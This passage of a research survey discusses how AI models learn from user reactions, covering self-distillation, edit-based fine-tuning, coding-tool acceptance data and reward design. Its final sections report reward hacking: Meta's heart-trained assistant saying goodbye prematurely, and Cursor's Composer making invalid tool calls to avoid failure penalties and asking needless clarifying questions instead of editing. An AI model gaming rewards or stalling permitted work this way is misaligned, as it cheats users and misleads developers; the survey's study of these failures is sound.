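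First, the model goes back over its original answer and computes the probability of each token, given the conversation up to that point. Then the developer adds the user's next message to the prompt, with a note that it comes from the future and should guide the answer. The model computes the probabilities of the same tokens again. The signal for each token is the difference between the logarithms:

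signal = log P(token | conversation, next message, earlier tokens) − log P(token | conversation, earlier tokens)

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model with access to the reply acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60, and that this falls to 0.06 when the user's reply is added to the context. The training signal for the comma is the change in log probability, log 0.06 − log 0.60, or about −2.3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.80 to 0.88, its signal is about +0.1. Training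 then discourages the extra words but not the answer itself, whereas a single negative label for the whole response would have discouraged both.

The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. They also tried training on 14,000 conversations picked at random. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

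| Test | Before | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they show that ordinary replies can improve a model's answers to new questions. IFEval and MMLU-Pro check answers with fixed rules, so a judge's stylistic preferences can't explain the gains there. But the method depends on how well the model understands the replies. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding.

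Self-distillation also avoids some of the labeling problem. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the signal was close to zero for every token. The lawyer's question about land is less clear-cut because it is related to the answer. A model that saw the question in advance might become less likely to end the answer where it did. That would help if most lawyers need to know about land, but would otherwise make answers longer for no reason.

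The model that sees the reply also tends to assume the user is right. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, the method increases the satisfaction of the user who replied, which may differ from what that user needs. If the lawyer wrongly corrects an accurate statement of the law, the signal may penalize the accurate words. The researchers warn that users could also steer a model toward unsafe behavior, since the method doesn't distinguish honest feedback from manipulation.

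An assistant can also be trained to predict the user's reply. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), the assistant drafts an answer, predicts the reply and, if it predicts a complaint, revises the draft before showing it. This raised accuracy on a shared mathematics task from 74.1% to 79.6%. The simulated users always replied, so the assistant could not learn that people who notice a mistake sometimes say nothing.

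### When learning decays

Small errors in interpreting replies can build up if a model learns from them every day. In the last of Kongsilp's five experiments, customers thanked a customer-service agent for failures they couldn't see. In the other four, the simulated users knew the outcome. A very small language model worked through 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. Its progress was scored out of 100 on 50 other shopping tasks.

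When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model instead judged its own work after hearing the user's comments, its average score in a year-long run peaked at 52 around the sixth day, fell back to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then had a separate model judge the attempts from users' reactions alone. One version of this judge mistook politeness for success. After the model failed to buy any shoes, one user wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this reaction its highest score, and the model learned from the failed attempt. Three of the five models trained with this judge learned from such messages on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 points, and never recovered.

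The next version first checked whether the message gave a clear verdict on the result. The model learned nothing from silence, sarcasm, "I guess that'll do" or thanks for the effort. On recorded reactions, the judge then mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

After two weeks, four of the five models trained with the new judge scored between 53 and 60. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their lessons came from successful attempts. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the models whose judge knew the outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the small number of lessons caused the decline, since models in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

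These results are a warning about unattended learning, but they may not apply to larger models or subtler skills. The model mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps. The improved judge's instructions also included an example almost identical to the message that had fooled the previous judge, which made the test easier.

### Edits to a draft

People who use an assistant to write a letter or report often correct the text themselves instead of replying. The log then contains both the assistant's draft and the user's version. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to learn from the pair. The model can learn to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that users edit less.

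The best method depends on how thoroughly the user edits. Imitation works well when the user fixes everything, because the edited text is then close to ideal. If the user fixes only the worst sentence, imitation also teaches the model the faults that remain, while comparison relies only on the new version being better than the old one. The researchers tested the first two methods with simulated users who edited either thoroughly or partially. The table shows how much editing a thorough user then had to do, relative to the length of the draft, so lower numbers are better.

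| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As expected, imitation barely improved summaries when the training edits were partial. But no method was best in every case, and learning from comparisons made summaries worse when the edits were thorough. Misra and colleagues therefore suggest training several models and using live edits to choose the one that suits the current users.

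All of this assumes that more editing means a worse draft and that an unedited draft needs no changes. But a flawed letter would get a perfect score if someone signed it without reading it.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, found a different problem in the edits of real professionals. They examined 30,000 patient visits, from more than 50 medical specialties, in which software listened to the conversation and drafted part of the clinical note. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one addition or change that the software's input doesn't support. For example, a doctor may add a test result that arrived after the patient left. Her edit is correct, but the result wasn't in the software's input, so training a model to reproduce the edit may teach it to invent plausible results.

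To test this with data they could publish, the researchers had small language models draft summaries of hospital stays from a public set of patient records. A larger model then edited the drafts to match what the patients' clinicians had written. Training on the raw edits made the summaries cover more of what clinicians considered important, but less faithful to the records. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

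The researchers then used a language model to find the unsupported edits and undo them before training. The summaries still improved, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. For eight of them, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained without the unsupported edits did at least as well as the original for nine.

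Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that reflected personal style, such as a preference for bullet points. This was less successful. The language model agreed with nurse practitioners about which edits were personal only 52% of the time, and removing them also discarded some useful corrections. (Edits to code raise similar questions, although a programmer can at least run the result.)

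### What changes with experts

An expert should be able to give better corrections than other users because she can name the clause that is wrong and say why. This kind of feedback helped most in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. There is some evidence that experts write more precisely. *RecQuest* (2025) found that experts mentioned about nine specific attributes per conversation with a product recommendation system, while novices mentioned about seven. The experts' messages were also slightly longer.

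Experts may have less reason to complain when an assistant makes a mistake. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) studied people who took a test with an AI assistant's help. Novices used it to learn about things they were unsure of, while experts mainly checked their own answers against it. Experts were more likely to notice when the assistant had made something up, and they ignored the false information. A lawyer who spots a wrong date can likewise correct it in her own memo faster than she can explain the error to the assistant.

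Suppose an assistant makes 100 mistakes with novices and another 100 with experts. The novices notice 20 and complain about 10. The experts notice 90, fix 80 themselves and complain about 10. The log contains 10 complaints from each group, so the developer can't tell from it that the experts noticed more than four times as many mistakes. The 80 mistakes that experts fixed themselves may even look like successes if the developer treats the lack of a complaint as a sign of a good answer.

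Wang and colleagues' model of copying allows for users who like an answer but don't act on it. They also point out that some answers are more likely than others to draw any reaction, and their correction tries to estimate that likelihood from the data. If experts and novices differ in how readily they react, a correction that ignores expertise will misjudge both groups.

It is also hard to tell from a conversation who is an expert. In the test-taking study, novices wrote longer messages with more jargon than experts did, which made the novices look more expert. Novices struggled to break problems down because they lacked knowledge, so some of their expert-sounding wording may have come from the test questions.

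*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison by expertise, covering 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. It used a language model to estimate how much each user knew about the topic. The model rated the user as a novice in 63.9% of conversations, proficient in 5.2% and an expert in only 1.6%, or about 400. As with search clicks, a model trained on everyone's replies would learn mostly from novices. Estimated satisfaction turned negative once the user was one level of expertise above the assistant, and this gap correlated with lower satisfaction much more strongly for complex tasks (−0.29) than for simple ones (−0.04).

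This suggests that experts leave signs of dissatisfaction when answers are too basic for them. But the same language model estimated both expertise and satisfaction from the conversations, so it might have rated someone who objected in technical terms as both expert and dissatisfied. The researchers also left out conversations with only one exchange, so the sample can't include experts who left after one poor answer.

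None of these studies reports how often verified experts correct, rephrase, ask for more or say nothing, compared with other users doing the same tasks. Liu and colleagues don't separate their users by expertise, and the edits that Jeong and colleagues studied came only from clinicians. To measure silent repairs, researchers would have to ask professionals to review their own conversations and mark the mistakes they noticed but didn't mention. Other specialists would then need to check the same answers for mistakes the first group missed.

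## What do programmers' acceptances, edits and approvals show?

Programmers leave fuller records of their work with AI than any other profession. Many now use agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and editing files. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's interface for outside developers. Programmers also keep their work in version-control software, which stores every commit (a saved set of changes) with its author and date. Researchers can therefore follow a piece of AI-written code for months after someone accepted it, which would be hard to do with a paragraph of legal advice.

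Suppose a programmer accepts a suggested function that adds sales tax to an invoice. A few minutes later she renames a variable. She commits the code that afternoon, and it passes the project's tests. Some time later, a customer complains that some totals are off by a cent, and a colleague rewrites the function. The coding tool's developer could use any of these events as a signal of the function's quality. The later events reflect more information about how the code performed, but the developer has to wait for them, and many things besides the original suggestion may have influenced them.

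### Acceptance

Programmers give the first signal within seconds, when they accept or reject a suggestion. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,239 suggestions that 113 programmers on 12 projects at a large technology company had accepted or rejected over six months.

Acceptance depended heavily on the programmer. Those who had accepted a large share of suggestions in the previous week were more likely to accept the next one. Suggestions were also more likely to be accepted in projects where a large share had been accepted that week. Accepted suggestions tended to come after longer gaps. The length of the suggestion, the time it took to generate and its similarity to the code above it made no significant difference.

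The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict, before the editor displayed a suggestion, whether the programmer would accept it. None of the network's 12 inputs described the suggestion itself. The network was right 97.3% of the time, but the reported error rates imply that programmers accepted only about a tenth of the suggestions in the test data, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing would score 50%, the network scored 92.2%.

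If a model can predict acceptance this well without access to the code, much of the variation in acceptance must come from the person and the setting. Programmers may still respond to quality. Length and similarity measure a suggestion only crudely, and the most useful input, the version of the code editor, may partly reflect quality. The company told the researchers that newer editor versions went with newer versions of the AI model, and programmers accepted more suggestions in older editors. The company attributed this to software libraries changing while the model still relied on older training data. That is plausible, but the editor's version also depends on the date and on who had installed the update.

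Jiang and colleagues also conclude that programmers care more about quality than speed, because people whose suggestions were longer and slower on average accepted more often. But the length and speed of an individual suggestion made no significant difference, so the people who received longer, slower suggestions may just be people who accept more.

They propose using the network to hide suggestions that the programmer would probably reject. This would interrupt people less, but it would mostly hide suggestions from those who seldom accept any. If an expert rejects 19 suggestions out of 20 because she is strict, the filter might hide the twentieth as well, and the log would not record the reaction of the person best able to judge it.

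### The first fifteen minutes

When programmers press Tab to accept a suggestion, they are often deciding to try the code out. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) studied what programmers did next. Their data came from an add-on to a popular code editor that offered suggestions from 20 AI models and saved the file whenever the programmer paused for a second. From these snapshots, the researchers collected about 53,600 edits that 1,141 programmers made to suggestions they had accepted.

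Most edits came soon after acceptance, and their number dropped steeply after 15 minutes. By then the programmers had abandoned 31% of the suggestions. In 21% of cases, their first edit removed the suggestion. A developer who counted every Tab press as a success would therefore include many suggestions that programmers soon discarded. The percentage of all accepted suggestions that were abandoned is probably lower than 31%, because the dataset leaves out suggestions that nobody edited.

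Programmers tended either to keep a suggestion almost whole or to delete it. In 36% of cases, less than 5% of the final code was the programmer's own addition. Liang and colleagues infer that programmers expect code to be usable almost at once and put little effort into repairing it. Their method may exaggerate this pattern. To make sure each snapshot still showed the original suggestion, they discarded any that no longer resembled it closely enough, but they kept complete deletions. If a programmer gradually rewrote a suggestion into something quite different, the data could have left out the later stages of that rewrite.

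The researchers used a language model to sort the snapshots by the purpose of the edit:

| Purpose of the edit | Share of snapshots | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change what the code does | 56% | Adding a method or changing the logic |
| Improve its quality | 14% | Fixing a syntax error or adding a comment |
| Customise it | 10% | Renaming a variable or changing a message |
| Remove it | 9% | Commenting out the whole suggestion |

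The first row is not simply a count of mistakes, because a programmer also changes what the code does when she builds on a sound suggestion. The tax lawyer's question about land built on a sound answer in the same way. The table also counts each snapshot separately, even when several come from the same suggestion. Half of the suggestions had four snapshots or fewer, while one had 424, so a few long stretches of work may account for much of the totals.

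Liang and colleagues also tested whether AI models could work out a programmer's intention from an edit. They gave each model a suggestion and the programmer's first change to it, and asked for the finished code. The best model scored 0.71 out of 1 on 15 problems the researchers wrote for the test. In 71% of the leading models' errors, the model undid the programmer's change and restored the original suggestion. Small models that the researchers had trained on real edits often made a different mistake, leaving the code as the programmer had changed it when it still needed work.

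The small models learned some kinds of edit much better than others from this training. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers to the 15 problems became about 0.3 closer to the correct text for customisation and quality edits, but only 0.07 closer for changes to what the code does. Yet changes to what the code does were the most common edits in the training data. Unlike renaming a variable, which follows a visible pattern, changing the logic depends on what the programmer wants the program to do, which she may not have written down.

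The suggestions in this study were short completions at the cursor, written by models from 2024 and early 2025. Programmers now often give an agent a whole task and may not look at the code until the agent finishes.

### Code that stays

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Using logs linked line by line to commits, the researchers found that users kept 59.4% of the agents' code. Users left most of the rest out of their commits, and the agents rewrote some of it, typically after the user had objected.

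Users kept the largest share of agents' code when they wrote the least themselves. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a practice known as vibe coding, and users kept 65.0% of what it produced. They kept 55.9% when both they and the agent contributed to the code. A developer who measured quality by how much code users keep would conclude that agents do their best work with little human help.

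A security scanner, however, found that vibe-coded commits introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as code they wrote with the agent. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate of vibe-coded code may reflect better code or less scrutiny. The scanner's results support the second explanation, but not conclusively, because some of the patterns scanners flag are harmless and people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project. Even so, rewarding an agent for code that survives would have rewarded it most in the sessions with the highest rate of vulnerabilities. This should concern companies such as Cursor that train on users' reactions.

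Tests check code without relying on the user's reaction. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If it fails, something is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence, because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. The invoice function passed because nobody had tested an amount exactly halfway between two cents. When an agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

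A project also has requirements that its tests don't cover. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported early evidence that agents working alone could often produce the main function a task called for, but typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Today's agents are much more capable, but a developer who scores them only on passing tests still gives them no credit for writing documentation and tests or following the project's style.

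### Later maintenance

A project's history shows over months whether people had to change the code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code that entered 215 open-source projects through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. People and agents did not modify agents' code any sooner than human-written code, and they modified both for similar reasons.

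The study also showed that a line's survival may depend little on the line itself and more on its place in the project, much as a click depends on a result's place on the page. A file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether someone would modify the agent's code than the text of the code was. Predictions based on size and recent changes scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. A careless line can last for years in a file that nobody opens, and a team rebuilding a file may soon remove good lines.

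Whether agents' code outlasts human code also depends on how researchers count. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that code written with an agent under human supervision lasted longer than human code, mostly because of GitHub's Copilot. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers defined a change differently and counted each line only once. The study found no difference for Devin, an agent that works more independently, but its data on Devin covered too few projects to detect one unless people changed Devin's code at less than a third, or more than three times, the rate of human code.

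People made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code, a result that held up however the researchers counted. This shows that people do most of the maintenance on that code. It isn't evidence of poor work by the agents, because the data don't show that their code needed more repairs than human code. A colleague who later rewrites an agent's function has to understand it first, and the log of the original session doesn't record how long that takes.

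### Asking programmers instead

Since logs are so ambiguous, a developer might prefer to ask programmers how AI has affected their work. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 professionals who used AI tools and separately examined two years of logs from 800 users of JetBrains code editors. Half of these users had used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it.

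In the survey, 50% of programmers said they edited their code about as often as before they used AI, 43.5% said they edited more and 6.5% said less. In the logs, AI users' monthly deletions grew by about 102 every month from October 2022, while non-users' grew by about 7.6. At that rate, an average AI user would have made over 2,000 more deletions a month by the end of the two years.

A survey answer about "editing" and a count of deletions can measure quite different things, so the contrast doesn't prove that the people in the survey were wrong. They were also different people from those in the logs. The AI users in the logs were typing more too, with their monthly total rising by 587 characters each month, compared with 75 for non-users. Someone who writes more code and deletes more of it may reasonably feel that her editing habits haven't changed. The logs also don't show that AI caused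 the rise, since the people who took up the assistant may already have been taking on more work.

In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, Becker and colleagues compared how much time programmers thought AI saved them with how long their tasks took. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

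These programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take matched the actual times fairly well (correlations of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect). They also supplied the working times behind the 19% figure. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe directly because each task gets done only once. Only the comparison between randomly chosen groups of tasks revealed it.

Their behavior would have been mixed evidence too. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code, which fits the slowdown. Yet many kept using Cursor, the editor METR had given them, and some said that working with AI took less effort. Programmers may sensibly prefer easier work to faster work, but a company that concluded from continued use that AI was saving time would have been wrong about this group.

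That trial is out of date because it tested the tools of early 2025, and agents have improved enormously since. Its programmers also knew their projects extremely well. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published the results and gave reasons not to rely on them.

| Programmers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
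|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. The larger problem is that the experiment lost the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

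Time had become hard to measure because some participants worked on one task while an agent worked on another, and couldn't say how long either had taken. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

Ordinary usage logs have a similar selection effect. They contain only the tasks that programmers chose to give to an AI, not the ones they kept for themselves. A developer can't tell from these logs whether the AI would have done well on the missing tasks, or whether the programmers were right to keep them.

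### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers who use an agent judge its actions as well as its code. When Anthropic studied autonomy in Claude Code, its coding agent, the agent normally asked for permission before each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

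Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user.) This suggests that they weren't simply growing careless. Anthropic explains both trends as a change in how people supervise. New users check each step in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

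This explanation makes sense, but the figures may also reflect differences between people. The data cover users who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. To reach 750 sessions by then, someone had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have been confident with agents from the start, and people who disliked the tool may have given up earlier. Following the same users over time would show how much of the change came from experience.

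Because of this trend, an approved command can mean different things in training data depending on the user's experience. A beginner who approves a command by hand has at least had the chance to read it, but once an experienced user has turned on automatic approval, commands run without her deciding on each one. A system that treated both as approvals would count the automatic ones as human agreement, even though the user may have been away from her desk.

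Users sometimes interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases, the user was correcting the agent or supplying technical information it lacked, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. A rule that counted every interruption as a failure would mislabel at least some good work, and the errors would affect experienced users most, since they interrupt more.

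Manual approvals are also weak evidence of careful review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate is expected. More worryingly, the report also found that paid testers in a test environment caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands (143 of 1,053), which suggests that many people approve out of habit, much like doctors with alert fatigue.

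### Do experts get better results?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined users' knowledge of the subject rather than their experience with the tool, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and catches the case the script gets wrong.

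The study counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved the goal and the session contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's own confirmation. In sessions of similar kind, value and subject, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, and users rated intermediate or higher did so 28–33% of the time. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91–92% for the other users.

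Experts also recovered from problems more often. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 15% of experts' and 4% of novices' still ended in verified success. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the advantage came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little more.

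Experts seem to use the tool differently, too. One instruction from an expert typically led to 12 actions by the agent, while one from a novice led to five. A developer who counted only messages would miss this difference and might wrongly conclude that experts were less engaged.

The measures of expertise and success overlap, however. The expertise rating was based partly on what users asked the agent to verify, and passing tests counted as a sign of verified success. A user who asks for tests is therefore likely to score higher on both, even if the finished program is no better. The expertise rating also took into account whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, yet pushing back on the agent's work counted as a sign of failure. The problem with tests affects the results for partial success less, because they didn't require firm evidence, but they still came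 from a model's reading of the same conversation.

The comparison between occupations has a similar weakness. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that skill at managing people may carry over to directing an agent, but also that managers may be more likely to tell the agent when they get what they wanted. An engineer who sees that the code works and closes the window leaves less evidence of success than a manager who writes "perfect, thanks". Anthropic didn't observe what happened to the code afterwards, so the results don't show whether the managers' programs worked any better.

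### Faster work and less understanding

These signals all concern the code or the programmer's reaction to it. A programmer may also need to understand what she has built well enough to explain it, extend it or notice when it goes wrong. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how that understanding changes when an agent writes the code.

Researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the student's files directly or a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so the student had to write or adapt the code. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own programs without looking at the code, such as which functions the program contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. The students then had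 20 minutes to add new features, and everyone had to use the chatbot.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but did much worse on the questions. When they had to extend their programs without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group. That small advantage came from starting with better code. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

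The agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew more about web programming produced better first programs with the chatbot, but beginners using the agent produced programs as good as those of more skilled students. The beginners still understood their own programs less well. A developer who looked only at the finished code could not tell which users could maintain it.

Students' understanding varied with how they accepted the agent's edits. Those who just sent their next request, which automatically accepted any waiting edits, answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 78% for those who accepted the changes file by file. The groups had only six and seven students, and the file-by-file group knew more to begin with, so this doesn't prove that careful review improves understanding. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot group's average.

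The experiment has limits. The participants were students working on a small program for course credit, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model. The researchers deliberately restricted the chatbot and didn't warn students about the questions. A professional who expected to maintain the code might have read it more carefully. Balepur and colleagues accept that understanding the code may not matter much in a personal project made for fun. It matters more in the open-source projects described above, where people still make most of the later changes to agents' code.

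Students who used the agent reported understanding their code less well, yet they still wanted to use it again. Even students in the chatbot group rated their preference for an agent on future tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. A student who accepted every edit would appear in a usage log as a satisfied user with a working program, whether or not she could explain any of the code.

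## What does a model learn when users' reactions become its reward?

When users' reactions become the reward, the model learns to get favourable reactions more often. Reactions that were a fair guide to quality in old logs can then stop being one, because the model starts to produce answers that were rare in those logs.

Users of Meta's chat assistant can put a heart on a reply, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Hearts looked like a sound signal, because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta saw in live tests.

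The researchers then trained three versions of a language model to raise scores for helpfulness and safety, and also rewarded two of them for predicted hearts. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgments. The researchers tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
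|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both heart-trained versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. In the old logs, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a conversation they had enjoyed, not because the goodbye had made the conversation better.

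The correlation of 0.95 did not reveal this because the check covered only the ten earlier versions. None of them had been trained to collect hearts, so they had no incentive to say goodbye early.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) turns this pattern into a definition of reward hacking. Write J(model, reward) for the average total reward that a model earns. Training on a proxy counts as reward hacking if two things are true:

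correlation(proxy, true reward) > 0, measured on the old model's behavior

J(new model, true reward) < J(old model, true reward)

A proxy can therefore pass every check on existing logs and still lead to a worse model. Meta's experiment fits the definition if the helpfulness score is the true reward. The fit is less clear if Meta also wanted a warmer assistant, since users did give more hearts. Han and colleagues took the common precaution of penalising the new model for moving too far from the old one, but the extra goodbyes still appeared.

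### Cursor Tab and the price of a suggestion

Cursor uses reinforcement learning on live users for two coding products. The simpler one is Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit as she types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turn acceptances into rewards. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give the model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

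0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when *p*, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 0.25, so the model learns to make no suggestion when *p* is lower. The method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects fresh data. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), assuming both models had the same number of chances to make one, and benefited from having fewer bad ones to dismiss. These figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better, since programmers often press Tab only to try the code out.

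A reward like this can also favour less useful suggestions. A one-word completion with a 90% chance of acceptance would earn 0.65 on average, while a ten-line function with a 40% chance would earn 0.15, even if the function would save far more time. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion, which should reduce the problem.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias in *When to Show a Suggestion?*. They trained a model on the reactions of 535 Microsoft programmers to GitHub's Copilot to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. Then they took 164 short Python problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every possible point, from the first word to the complete code. They used the model to pick the version of each solution that a programmer would be most likely to accept.

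Every candidate was correct as far as it went, so the best choice was usually the complete solution. When the model saw only a description of the problem, its choices were spread evenly over all lengths. When it also saw at least the first line of the code, it chose a candidate that ended within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems, and a single token in at least 40. A programmer is more likely to agree with the start of a solution than with all of it, so a tool can raise its acceptance rate by offering code in very small pieces.

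The test used predicted acceptances, and no programmer saw the fragments. The model had also learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with. But GitHub later reached a similar view of Copilot. In *The road to better completions*, it explains that it originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many simple, short suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters programmers keep.

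### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole tasks, so its rewards depend on a longer chain of actions. Its five-hour training cycle, like Tab's shorter one, is meant to train each version on reactions to that version or a very recent one. Jackson and colleagues write that older data would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. In the live comparison of Composer 1.5, edits persisted more often, complaints fell, and users waited 10.3% less time for a response. The shorter wait may explain some of the fall in complaints. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

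Composer also learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It uses tool calls to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is 1 for a good result and −1 for a bad one, and that the model has a 30% chance of succeeding at a hard task. Its average reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An invalid call avoids this penalty because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

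The other problem was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the code it changed, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made the model stop asking once the request was clear. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

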